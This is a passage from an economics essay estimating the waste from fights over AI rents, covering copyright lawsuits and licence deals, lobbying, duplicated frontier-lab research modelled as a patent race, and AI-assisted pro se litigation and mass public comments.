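Very large claims are therefore harder to settle unless both sides know a lot about the case. Exchanging documents can help. In Bartz, the court noted that both sides were "reasonably well informed of the true universe of facts" when they agreed terms. So some legal work that looks wasteful may prevent a more expensive trial. But it has to happen early enough, because once each side in the example has spent $10 million, settling saves only $20 million and the settlement range shrinks to $290–310 million.

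A defeat may also cost the lab more than the publisher would gain. If it would lead to another $4 billion in successful claims, the lab should be willing to pay up to $1.52 billion to avoid a ruling. But a large payment might encourage other publishers to sue, which gives the lab a reason to offer less or to fight. Bloomberg Government reports that lawyers have doubted the Bartz settlement will lead to many similar deals.

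At the other extreme, the publisher has no reason to go to trial if its chance of winning is below 2 percent, because its expected award would be less than its $20 million in costs. A lab that is confident that the chance is that low can refuse to pay anything.

### What the main deals are worth

Reported licence fees are much smaller than the damages rights holders seek in court. The Wall Street Journal put the New York Times's 2025 licence to Amazon at $20–25 million a year, slightly more than the Times was spending to sue two other AI companies. News Corp, which owns the Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. News Corp's 2026 deal with Meta was reportedly worth up to $50 million a year.

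Some music companies settled their lawsuits through licensing deals. In late 2025 Universal Music settled with the AI music generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its competitor Suno. The companies agreed to work together on licensed services but did not publish the sums.

Book licences are the best comparison with Bartz. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title to let an AI company train on their books for three years, with another $2,500 going to HarperCollins. The $5,000 total is more than the $3,127 Anthropic is paying for each claimed book, although Anthropic's payment covers only past copying. HarperCollins asked for permission for selected titles, which the buyer presumably wanted in particular.

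The three news deals come to about $120 million a year. If all AI licences were worth $500 million and the parties spent 5 percent of that on negotiating them, the resource cost would be $25 million. The $500 million and the 5 percent are guesses, but the resource cost would have to be several times higher to come close to that of the lawsuits.

### A toll on AI or payment for work it needs

OpenAI accuses the New York Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". On this view, licence fees only make AI more expensive, because the articles already exist and training on them doesn't use them up. Publishers reply that models depend on people continuing to write, and that few will if AI companies can take their work without paying. Both sides have a financial interest, but their arguments fit different kinds of content.

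The toll argument is strongest for old work. Suppose 1,000 out-of-print books would give a model an improvement worth $500,000. At $3,000 a book, they would cost $3 million, so the developer would leave them out. Users would lose the improvement, the authors would get nothing, and the fee could not encourage anyone to write books that already exist.

Licence fees for new work are different because they can fund work that wouldn't otherwise be done. Suppose an investigation costs a newspaper $100,000, readers will pay $80,000 for it, and an AI company's customers would gain $60,000 from having it in their answers. The newspaper won't investigate for its readers' money alone, but it will if the AI company pays a licence fee of between $20,000 and $60,000, and society then gains $40,000. The case for paying is stronger if people read the AI's answer instead of the newspaper, because the newspaper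 then loses some of its $80,000.

There is some evidence that AI can reduce the supply of the material it learns from. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to those sites. A licence fee supports new work only if it reaches someone who would otherwise do less of it. People answered questions on Stack Overflow without pay, so a fee paid to the site's owner would not necessarily bring them back.

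In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) modelled the choice between protecting training data and letting developers use it freely. When a model uses few enough sources for the developer to negotiate with each owner, protection gives better results. When there are too many sources for that, the better choice depends on how much the model harms the owners and how much it needs their content. A rule that decides afterwards whether a particular use was fair can give better results than either option. According to Rijo, Gans now supports OpenAI's fair-use defence in New York.

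Having many owners can also push the price too high. Suppose a model needs the permission of *n* owners, and the share of possible uses that remains worthwhile at a total price *P* is 1 − *P*. A single owner of all the rights would maximise income, *P*(1 − *P*), by charging 1/2, and half the uses would go ahead. If the owners set prices separately, each takes the others' prices as given and charges 1/(*n* + 1), so the total is *n*/(*n* + 1). With ten owners, the total price is 0.91 and only 9 percent of uses go ahead. The owners' combined income also falls, from 0.25 to 0.08. Selling all the rights together would leave both the owners and the developer better off.

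That calculation applies only if every owner's permission is essential. A developer can usually do without any one book, and if it can legally leave a book out with little loss, the book's owner has almost no bargaining power. Without a collective licence or a threat of damages, the market price of a licence for a single book could be close to zero, even though books as a whole are very valuable to AI.

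The Bartz payments show that the amount paid under legal threat can have little to do with a work's value. A bestseller and an obscure monograph each earn about $3,127. Some authors get nothing for a pirated book because their publisher did not register it with the Copyright Office in time. Authors and publishers now have good reason to register everything, whether or not anyone wants to use it. Some of that paperwork will be wasted, although it is cheap and helps developers find out whom to pay.

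The New York ruling could reveal how much of today's licence fees is a toll. Suppose the publisher with a 30 percent chance of winning $1 billion also offers a daily feed of new articles, which is worth $50 million to the lab and costs $5 million to supply. A deal covering both the feed and the legal claim would cost between $285 million and $370 million. If a court then ruled that training was fair use, the publisher could sell only the feed, for between $5 million and $50 million. At the midpoints of these ranges, the price would fall from $327.5 million to $27.5 million, so $300 million of the original price was payment for the legal risk. If real fees fall that sharply after a ruling for OpenAI, most of the money was a toll, but if they barely change, AI companies were mainly paying for access to new work.

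## Deciding how much research and compute spending is a fight over a prize

Labs and cloud companies spend far more on research and data centres than on lobbyists or lawyers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The middle estimates above for politics, lawsuits and licence negotiations add up to $445 million a year, or about 0.06 percent of that. OpenAI alone spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). If 3 percent of that only helped decide who leads, OpenAI would have wasted about $570 million, more than the whole industry's political and legal fights cost. The estimate therefore depends more on the share of research counted as waste than on any other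 choice.

### Why a race can attract too much research

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each company pays for research at the start and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Spending more brings the invention forward, which is a real gain. It also makes a company more likely to finish before its rival, which is a gain only at the rival's expense. The company has no reason to distinguish between these gains when it decides how much to spend.

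Let *R* be the value of the prize on the day someone wins it, *r* the yearly discount rate, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ the rates at which the two companies are likely to succeed. A rate of 0.5 a year means that a company working alone would take two years on average. Today's value of the first company's expected prize is

*R* · *h*₁ / (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *r*)

Suppose the prize is worth $12.25 billion, *r* is 10 percent, and every $1 billion of research adds 0.1 to a company's rate. (In Loury's version, extra research eventually has diminishing returns.) If *c* is this effect of research on the rate, an extra dollar raises the first company's expected prize by

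*Rc*(*h*₂ + *r*) / (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *r*)²

When both companies spend $3 billion, each has a rate of 0.3, and the formula gives 12.25 × 0.1 × 0.4/0.7², which is 1. The last dollar each company spends adds a dollar to its own expected prize, so neither wants to change its budget. But that dollar adds only *Rcr*/(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *r*)², or 25 cents, to the two companies' combined expected prize. The other 75 cents is business stealing, because it comes out of the rival's expected prize.

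| | Total research | Average wait | Expected prize, in today's money | Left after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies acting together | $2.5 billion | 4 years | $8.75 billion | $6.25 billion |
| Two companies racing | $6 billion | 20 months | $10.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Three companies racing | $7.6 billion | 16 months | $10.8 billion | $3.2 billion |

When a third company joins the race, each company spends less, but total spending rises and the invention arrives sooner. Loury found that this pattern holds generally, and that too many companies enter such races. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. They also found that competition in selling existing products can slow innovation.

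If both racing companies halved their research, they would save $3 billion, but the expected value of the prize would fall by about $1.3 billion because they would wait longer for it. So 56 percent of the money they cut had been wasted. That is lower than the 75 percent wasted from the last dollar, because the first dollars spent on an invention do more good than the last ones.

So far this counts only the two companies' gains. If customers and other businesses would gain another $36.75 billion from the invention, three times the prize, then the last dollar spent on research is worth a dollar to society, and $6 billion is the right amount to spend. If they would gain more than that, even a race produces too little research.

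### What ordinary research is worth to everyone else

In most industries, the benefits to others seem to be large enough. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimated that research by American companies returned at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis with 1,985 companies instead of 705 and data up to 2015, and found a ratio of about four.

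These returns are hard to measure because a company's research can help some companies and hurt others. Both studies separated the two effects by measuring how similar each pair of companies was in the kinds of patents they held and in the industries they sold in. In the newer data, a company's market value was about 3 percent higher when companies with similar technology did 10 percent more research, and just under 1 percent lower when the extra research came from companies selling similar products.

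Lucking and colleagues combined such estimates to calculate the return on an extra $100 of accumulated research. The split in this table follows from their formulas.

| Yearly effect of an extra $100 of research | Amount |
|---|---|
| The company's own extra output | $3.50 |
| Business taken from rivals | $10.10 |
| *Return to the company* | *$13.60* |
| Extra output at other companies that learn from it | $54.20 |
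| *Return to society* (own output plus others' output) | *$57.70* |

Almost three quarters of the company's return was business stealing. In the original study, the company's return was $20.70 and society's was $55, and the same formula suggests that about half of the company's return was business stealing. Yet the average research project in either sample easily passes the equal-cut test, because a cut would cost other companies far more than it saved. Companies can therefore do too little research even when much of their return comes from business stealing.

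Companies with similar technology may simply prosper at the same time. To check, Lucking and colleagues used changes in research tax credits, which alter how much research companies do for reasons unrelated to their neighbours' prospects. The estimated benefit to neighbours' market value then fell by about two thirds, but the estimated effect on their productivity, which determines the return to society, was slightly larger than before. The exact returns are less certain, because the calculation treats all companies as alike and assumes that half of what rivals lose in market value comes from lower output and half from lower prices.

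Some evidence points the other way for very large companies. Bao and Eeckhout (2023), in *Killer Innovation*, argue that dominant firms do too much research in order to keep competitors out, while small firms do too little or never enter. They estimate the resulting loss at more than 15 percent of American output in 2019. That estimate depends heavily on the assumptions of their model of the whole economy, but the mechanism could apply to companies as large as Google and Meta.

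### Why frontier AI may differ from the average

In the average industry, many companies that learn from a discovery sell different products, so they can put it to new uses without taking the discoverer's customers. Among frontier labs, the companies best placed to learn from a discovery are the discoverer's closest competitors, and they may well have been about to make it themselves.

The labs' products have often been very similar. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) notes that in November 2024 the top-ranked model would have beaten the fourth-ranked in only 57.7 percent of head-to-head comparisons. Sixteen labs had overtaken OpenAI's original GPT-4 within about a year of its release. *The road not taken*, an article on how competing firms choose research projects, shows that in a large class of theoretical models the market tries too few different approaches. If several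 labs put most of their money into the same approach, society gets less variety than the same spending could have bought.

Much of the duplication probably happens before the final training run. The research group Epoch AI found that final runs took only a small share of research computing spending at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes on experiments, and labs keep many of the results secret. Suppose three labs each spend $1 billion finding out that the same training method doesn't work. If the first had published its result, the other two could have saved $2 billion in total. Repeating an experiment can still be useful, because the first lab may have made a mistake, or a method that failed for one team may work for another. Having several similar models also keeps prices down, which benefits users even though it adds no new capabilities.

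Imitation is also quick. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months. How much waste a short lead implies depends on why the follower is so close. In the two-company model, the stolen part of the gain from the last dollar is *h*₂/(*h*₂ + *r*). If a rival would have made the same advance independently four months later on average, *h*₂ is 3 and the stolen part is 97 percent. Customers and other businesses would then have to gain 30 times the prize to make the last dollar worth spending. In 2024 American users gained about 14 times what four large AI companies earned from generative AI in the United States. For 2026 the users' gain is less than twice American AI revenue. Both ratios are well below 30, though neither is quite the right one, since the survey misses much of what employers gain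 and the labs are racing for future profits rather than today's sales.

If the follower is close only because it copies the leader, the conclusion is nearly the opposite. Without the leader's research, the follower might have taken years to reach the same point, and everyone who uses the copy benefits from work they didn't pay for. Such spillovers made research look so valuable in the study by Bloom and colleagues. So a four-month lag could indicate either waste or unusually large public benefits. Both probably happen, but there is no good measure of how much there is of each.

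Large benefits to users are the main reason to think that even duplicated research may be worthwhile. But American users' surplus grew between March and July 2026 because more people used AI, not because the value per user rose. At least over those months, better models did not visibly make AI more valuable to the typical user. The return to society would also be lower if faster research makes a catastrophe more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds this risk to the patent-race model.

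### Separating research costs from transfers

Capital spending is the most visible cost of the AI boom. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion for the whole year and Microsoft about $170 billion. Fitzgerald puts Google's spending at $195–205 billion and Meta's at $135–145 billion, and thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

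Most of this money isn't spent on the frontier race, so applying a business-stealing share to the totals would be a mistake. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. The labs use much of their capacity to serve customers. They also rent many of their chips from cloud companies, so adding the cloud companies' capital spending to the labs' research budgets would count some chips twice.

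Figures for future commitments are even less suitable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, explains that the total combines short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years and includes some items unrelated to data centres.

The labs' own research spending is a better base. Besides OpenAI's $19 billion in 2025, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing to train its models, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 figures will be much higher. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Both companies use some of their computing to serve customers rather than for research.

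Some of this research money is a transfer. Korinek and Vipra note that the supply of AI experts can't grow quickly, because expertise takes years to acquire, so competition among labs for researchers mostly raises their pay. Suppose a lab pays $3 million a year to a researcher whose work at a university would be worth $500,000. The resource cost is the $500,000 of university work that nobody does, and the other $2.5 million is a transfer from the lab's owners to the researcher. If the researcher comes from a rival lab instead, the resource cost is the value lost to the rival's project, which may be very little if both labs were working on the same thing.

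High pay can still cause waste by changing what people do. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent by 2022. Some of the resulting loss of university research and teaching is a real cost of the race, though it doesn't appear in any lab's accounts. In the longer run, high pay also attracts more people into the field, which is useful if they do useful research but wasteful if their work only helps one lab keep up with another.

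Chip prices work in a similar way. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. Suppose another company has the same mix, buys all its chips from Nvidia, and spends two thirds of its equipment budget on them. It would then spend about $43 of every $100 of infrastructure spending on chips. Nvidia's latest profit was 56 percent of its revenue, so about $24 of that would go to Nvidia's shareholders. The rest of the $100 pays mostly for labour, materials, factories and power equipment that could have produced something else. The $24 is an upper estimate of the rent, because some of it rewards Nvidia's past research.

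With an allowance for cloud companies' profits and researchers' pay, a reasonable rough guess is that 30 percent of a lab's research spending is transfers. That leaves about $13.3 billion of OpenAI's $19 billion as resource cost. The transfer share would be higher for a lab that spends more of its budget on star researchers.

Data centres that nobody needs would waste resources, but investors' losses are a poor measure of that waste. Gartner (2026), a research firm, calculates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending, their financing costs and a 12 percent return. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that Gartner expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion. Gartner also warns that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of investment.

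Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and has to sell it for $4 billion. If the buyer runs it at full capacity and customers get $10 billion of value, the original owner has lost $6 billion but society has lost nothing. If the data centre stands empty, society has lost the $10 billion, minus the value of anything that can be reused. Servers usually last about six years, so idle ones lose their value quickly, while buildings and power connections may still be useful decades later.

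There is little sign of empty data centres so far. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. SpaceX, which built up computing capacity very quickly, now rents some of it to its competitors Anthropic and Google, so capacity that might have been stranded is in use. It makes sense to leave stranded data centres out of the estimate for 2026 and add them later if they appear.

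### A low, a middle and a high share

The shares below apply to the resource cost of frontier labs' research, excluding transfers. Each share estimates how much of that cost is wasted, judged by what would happen if all the labs cut their research equally, so it already accounts for benefits to users and other companies. The last column applies the shares to OpenAI's 2025 research as an illustration.

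| | Share wasted | Of OpenAI's $13.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% | $0 |
| Middle | 25% | $3.3 billion |
| High | 75% | $10 billion |

The low share assumes that frontier AI research is like the average research in the two American studies. In that case, some of each lab's gain still comes at its rivals' expense, but others learn so much from the work that society would lose more than it saved by cutting it. The low share is most plausible if followers depend heavily on copying the leaders, or if AI brings large benefits that don't show up in the labs' revenue or the surveys of users.

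The middle share rests on guesses that half of the research produces knowledge worth at least what it costs, and that the other half is a race like the one between the two companies. In that race, 56 percent of the money cut by halving the budgets had been waste, so the share for all research is half of that, or 28 percent, rounded to 25. The labs' models are too similar for zero to be a convincing central estimate, and the evidence of spillovers from research is too strong for a figure much above a half.

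The high share assumes that rivals would soon have made the same discoveries themselves, so nobody outside the lab learns anything new. Without the spillovers in the calculation by Lucking and colleagues, only $3.50 of the company's $13.60 return is new output, and the other $10.10, or 74 percent, is business taken from rivals. That percentage applies to the last dollars a company spends. Earlier dollars are usually more useful, so applying it to a whole research budget gives something close to an upper limit.

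## Adding up the estimate and projecting it forward

Political, legal and licensing fights over AI rents waste roughly $290 million a year in the United States, or about 0.16 percent of what American users gain from AI. Adding the wasted part of frontier research raises the total to about $18 billion, or 10 percent. The $290 million estimate could be wrong by a factor of almost three in either direction. The total with research included could be anywhere from under 0.1 percent to about 40 percent of users' gains, because nobody knows how much of the labs' research only takes business from rivals.

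### The narrow estimate

The narrow estimate takes what companies, rights holders and campaign groups spend, and removes the part that informs lawmakers or clarifies the law.

| $ million a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40 | 100 | 210 |
| Election spending | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Share of political spending wasted | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| *Political waste* | *40* | *112* | *261* |
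| Lawsuits | 126 | 260 | 640 |
| Negotiating licences | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| Share of legal spending wasted | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| *Legal waste* | *68* | *178* | *536* |
| **Narrow total** | **108** | **290** | **797** |

The licence row is the weakest. It puts the cost of negotiations at 2, 5 or 15 percent of $500 million in fees, and all of those numbers are guesses. The estimate also leaves out any harm from the resulting laws and rulings.

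### Adding research

The wide estimate uses research spending for 2026, the same year as the other figures. Judging by its revenue and operating loss, OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, if 56 percent goes to research, as in 2025, it spends about $53 billion a year on research. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025. If that grew fourfold, as its total compute spending did, it comes to about $16 billion. The total for the two labs is about $70 billion. Google, Meta and SpaceX don't publish comparable figures, so the middle column adds a guess of $30 billion for them and the high column a guess of $70 billion.

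| $ billion a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs' research | 70 | 100 | 140 |
| After removing 30% for transfers | 49 | 70 | 98 |
| Share wasted | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| *Research waste* | *0* | *17.5* | *73.5* |
| Narrow total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Wide total** | **0.1** | **17.8** | **74.3** |

Dividing both totals by users' surplus of $183 billion and by American AI revenue of about $100 billion gives these shares:

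| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow total / users' surplus | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.44% |
| Narrow total / AI revenue | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.80% |
| Wide total / users' surplus | 0.06% | 9.7% | 41% |
| Wide total / AI revenue | 0.11% | 18% | 74% |

The high column is unlikely, since every input would have to be at the top of its range at once. The wide shares are probably too high for two other reasons. The labs' research also benefits employers and people in other countries, whom the survey of American users leaves out, and most of the benefits of this year's research will come later. Users' surplus almost doubled between 2024 and July 2026. If it doubles again in the next two years, the middle wide total would be only about 5 percent of the surplus in 2028.

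### What moves the result most

The share of research that is wasted affects the wide estimate far more than anything else does. With $70 billion of research costs, each percentage point adds $700 million, more than twice the narrow total. Raising that share from 0 to 75 percent, with everything else at its middle value, increases the wide estimate from 0.16 to 29 percent of users' surplus. Raising the research budget from $70 billion to $140 billion increases it only from about 7 to 14 percent.

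The narrow estimate is most sensitive to the cost of lawsuits. The total ranges from about $206 million to $528 million between the low and high figures for lawsuits, and from $248 million to $367 million between those for lobbying. Better data on lawsuits may be coming. PYMNTS's *The First Big AI Legal Bill* (2026) counted 17 AI legal matters at ten companies and found that litigation costs were starting to appear in their financial filings.

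Contest theory predicts much more spending on politics and law than this. Investors seem to expect Anthropic to earn rents of about $130 billion a year. In September, Campaign Legal Center put OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion, which at a 10 percent return would mean up to another $100 billion a year. The narrow fights cost $445 million, including any useful spending, or 0.2 percent of the two labs' combined $230 billion. Most of that $230 billion doesn't depend on courts or governments. But even if only a tenth of it did, the fights would use up about 2 percent of the rent at stake. Contest theory predicts that two equal rivals with *d* at 1 would use up 50 percent.

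Research spending comes much closer to the prediction. The $230 billion is what investors expect to be left after research costs, so the prize before those costs is about $300 billion a year. The two labs spend $70 billion on research, or 23 percent of that prize, which is what two equal rivals would spend in total if *d* were about 0.5. So labs seem to compete for AI rents mainly by building better models, and most of the argument about waste is about whether society needs all those models so soon.

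### Errors that change the answer

The easiest mistake is to count settlements as waste. Adding Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment would more than quadruple the $445 million, although the dispute used up less than $90 million of resources.

People can also count the same rent twice, at two levels of the supply chain. Suppose a lab would make $10 billion a year if it could buy chips at cost, but the chip designer's markup takes $6 billion of that. The lab keeps $4 billion, and the total rent is still $10 billion. Adding the chip designer's $6 billion to the lab's original $10 billion gives $16 billion, and a fight that cost $5 billion would seem to use up 31 percent of the rent instead of 50 percent. People can count costs twice too. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) adds the lobbying spending of 11 technology companies to that of their trade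 associations, so its total of $20 million for one quarter may include members' dues twice.

Another error is to divide several years of spending by one year of revenue. POGO reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. Dividing that total by American AI revenue in 2025 gives 0.09 percent. But the companies spent roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about $25 million a year. That is 0.025 percent of 2026 revenue, so the 0.09 percent figure is almost four times too high.

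### Why better technology can favour taking

A share for 2026 may not last, since AI can help people compete for rents as well as create value. Glode and Ordoñez (2024), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, modelled what happens when technology improves both activities. Two firms each have a fixed amount of resources, such as staff. Each puts *s* into making things and *x* into taking from its rival. Making produces output worth *m* · *f*(*s*), and taking captures a share *t* · *g*(*x*) of the rival's output. So *m* measures how productive making is, and *t* does the same for taking. In this slightly simplified notation, firm 1's payoff is

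*m* · *f*(*s*₁) · [1 − *t* · *g*(*x*₂)] + *m* · *f*(*s*₂) · *t* · *g*(*x*₁)

The first part is what the firm keeps of its own output, and the second is what it takes from its rival. The firm moves staff from one activity to the other until the last person is worth the same in both. Writing *f*′ and *g*′ for the effect of a little more effort, this happens when

*m* · *f*′(*s*₁) · [1 − *t* · *g*(*x*₂)] = *m* · *f*(*s*₂) · *t* · *g*′(*x*₁)

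Since *m* appears on both sides, it cancels out. Better tools for making things raise a firm's own output, but they also raise the rival's output in the same proportion, so there is more to take. A rise in *t* does not cancel, because it makes taking more rewarding and also makes production less rewarding, since the rival will take more of what the firm makes. So when technology improves both activities for everyone, firms shift resources toward taking, even if making improved much more.

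This is true only of progress that the whole industry shares. If only one firm gets better at production, its output becomes more valuable while its rival's stays the same, and it puts more resources into production.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Give each firm one unit of resources, and let both activities have square-root returns, so that quadrupling the effort doubles the result. Both firms make the same choice, and the condition becomes

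(1 − *t*√*x*)/√*s* = *t*√*s*/√*x*

Multiplying both sides by √*s*√*x* gives √*x* − *tx* = *ts*. Because *s* is 1 − *x*, the right-hand side is *t* − *tx*, so √*x* = *t*. The share of resources spent on taking, *x*, is therefore *t*².

If *t* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of resources going to taking rises from 4 to 16 percent. Output is *m*√(1 − *t*²), so if *m* doubles at the same time, output rises from 0.98 to 1.83 times the original *m*, which is a factor of 1.87 rather than 2. With 16 percent of resources going to taking, output is only 8 percent lower than it would be with none, because the staff who move to taking are those who were adding least to output.

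The loss grows quickly at higher values of *t*. If *m* and *t* keep rising in proportion, output peaks when *t* is about 0.71 and firms spend half their resources on taking. Beyond that point, better technology makes everyone poorer. Glode and Ordoñez get a similar reversal with different functions. In their example, firms also bid the price of resources above what it would be if nobody were taking, which could help explain high pay in industries that mix production with taking.

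### When the result fails

In the model, not all progress increases rent-seeking. If AI improved only making, the share spent on taking would stay the same. The share can fall if the amount at stake doesn't grow with the rival's output. Suppose taking wins *t*√*x* whatever the rival produces. In the square-root case, the share is then *t*²/(*t*² + *m*²), which is 3.8 percent when *t* is 0.2 and *m* is 1. Doubling both *t* and *m* leaves the share unchanged, but doubling only *m* cuts it to 1 percent.

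Which version applies depends on the fight. Glode and Ordoñez give the example of a lawsuit in which the winner gets a fixed compensation or everything the defendant has, whichever is smaller. If the defendant can't pay the compensation in full, a more productive defendant is a better target and the main result holds. Otherwise, extra output doesn't add to what the winner can collect. American copyright damages against a rich lab mostly fall into the second case, because the law caps them at $150,000 per work however much the lab earns. Licence fees and taxes can rise with an industry's income, so fights over those fit the main model better.

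Technology can also make taking less productive, for example by making it easier to prove who owns something. Glode and Ordoñez therefore recommend that governments tax or penalise taking, or strengthen property rights, instead of only subsidising innovation. They apply the model to high-frequency trading, where the same fast systems help firms both serve clients and exploit other traders' orders. But they don't estimate *t* for any industry, so we can't use the model to estimate how far AI has raised it.

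### AI in the courts

The best evidence that AI makes taking from others cheaper comes from lawsuits. Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners, in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. For two decades, about 11 percent of these cases involved someone without a lawyer, but the share had risen to 16.8 percent by the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose similarly, from 11.3 to 16.9 percent, in about 2.8 million filings.

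The increase came mostly in simpler cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. The share barely rose in complex areas such as patents. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, but 18 percent of those from early 2026. They can't prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to the same tools at about the same time. But the timing and the types of case make AI the most likely explanation.

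These cases now involve more paperwork too. By the second quarter of 2025, courts recorded 158 percent more filings and orders in the first six months of cases without lawyers than they did before AI. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of cases, but filings and orders per case also rose by 38 percent. They rose by 23 percent in cases where the parties had lawyers, so both sides may be writing more in response to each other. Shah and Levy warn that this could become an arms race.

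Companies are already complaining about the cost. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, cites a law firm's finding that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose 49 percent in 2025. The law firm Baker Donelson argues in *The Rise of AI-Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation* that AI keeps weak cases alive for longer. Both firms work for employers. Shah and Levy found no sign that cases last longer, as about the same share ended within six months as before. But the cases have become busier, which can still make them more expensive to defend.

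None of this belongs in the estimate for 2026, since most of these people are suing employers, lenders or government agencies over matters unrelated to AI rents, but it shows what could happen to *t*. The evidence is much weaker for the copyright and trade secret cases that AI companies fight, because those cases need experts and months of exchanging documents. Patent cases haven't grown, which suggests that a chatbot doesn't yet replace much of that work.

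Cheaper filing also makes spending a worse measure of waste. If an AI-written motion costs the plaintiff $1 but takes $2,000 worth of the judge's and opponent's time, counting only the plaintiff's spending misses almost all of the cost. The number of federal judges is largely fixed by law, and current guidance forbids them to use AI to draft opinions. Future estimates should therefore include the time of courts and agencies, which the narrow total leaves out.

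### Public comments and lobbying

Government agencies have a similar problem. They usually have to let the public comment on proposed rules and must respond to every significant point. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that agencies already have software to group comments with similar wording, so 10,000 copies of a form letter take little work. AI can write 10,000 different versions, and staff then have to check whether any of them contains something new. A group could use this to delay a rule without persuading anyone.

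GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) found that AI-written comments on proposed tax rules were making it harder for the IRS to spot duplicates, and that the IRS had no policy for dealing with them. Some proposed rules attract tens of thousands of comments.

The best-known suspected case is less conclusive. An air quality agency in southern California received 20,000 comments against a rule meant to encourage heat pumps, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). The agency's director got an email thanking him for opposing the rule. Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the people who had supposedly written in. Only five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing. That suggests someone used people's names without permission, but five replies are too few to show how often. The agency also did not establish that AI wrote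 the comments, and people faked comments long before chatbots existed.

Agencies can also reduce the rewards of mass commenting. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require every agency to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments within a year. If agencies consider only the arguments, not how many people make them, sending another thousand versions of the same comment will only cause delay.

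There is plenty of evidence that lobbying has grown, but very little that AI has made it cheaper. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that lobbying firms' income from AI work was 38 percent higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. POGO found a 61 percent rise for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The number of AI bills in Congress is a simpler explanation for this growth than better technology. AI can draft a briefing or summarise a bill, but lobbyists also sell access to people who trust them, and there is no reason to expect a chatbot to make that access much cheaper.

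### Cheaper law for people without lawyers

Calling all of this rent-seeking would be unfair to many of the people involved. Someone with a good claim for $10,000 may have no way to pursue it if a lawyer would cost $15,000. An employer or lender who knows this can break the law at little risk. On this view, AI is helping people protect what was already theirs, and some of the new lawsuits are a sign that the courts are working better.

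The court records partly support this argument. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. The number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896, so there is little sign of people using AI to defend themselves when sued. But plaintiffs may be defending their rights too, as when a worker sues over discrimination.

Their results are harder to interpret. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study in which plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017. That figure presumably leaves out settlements. In Shah and Levy's data, about a fifth of the cases that ended within six months were settled, and that share rose slightly after AI arrived. The number of these settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter. If AI had mainly brought in hopeless claims,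 the share that settled should have fallen. But some companies may be paying only to avoid legal costs, and the records don't show how much anyone received.

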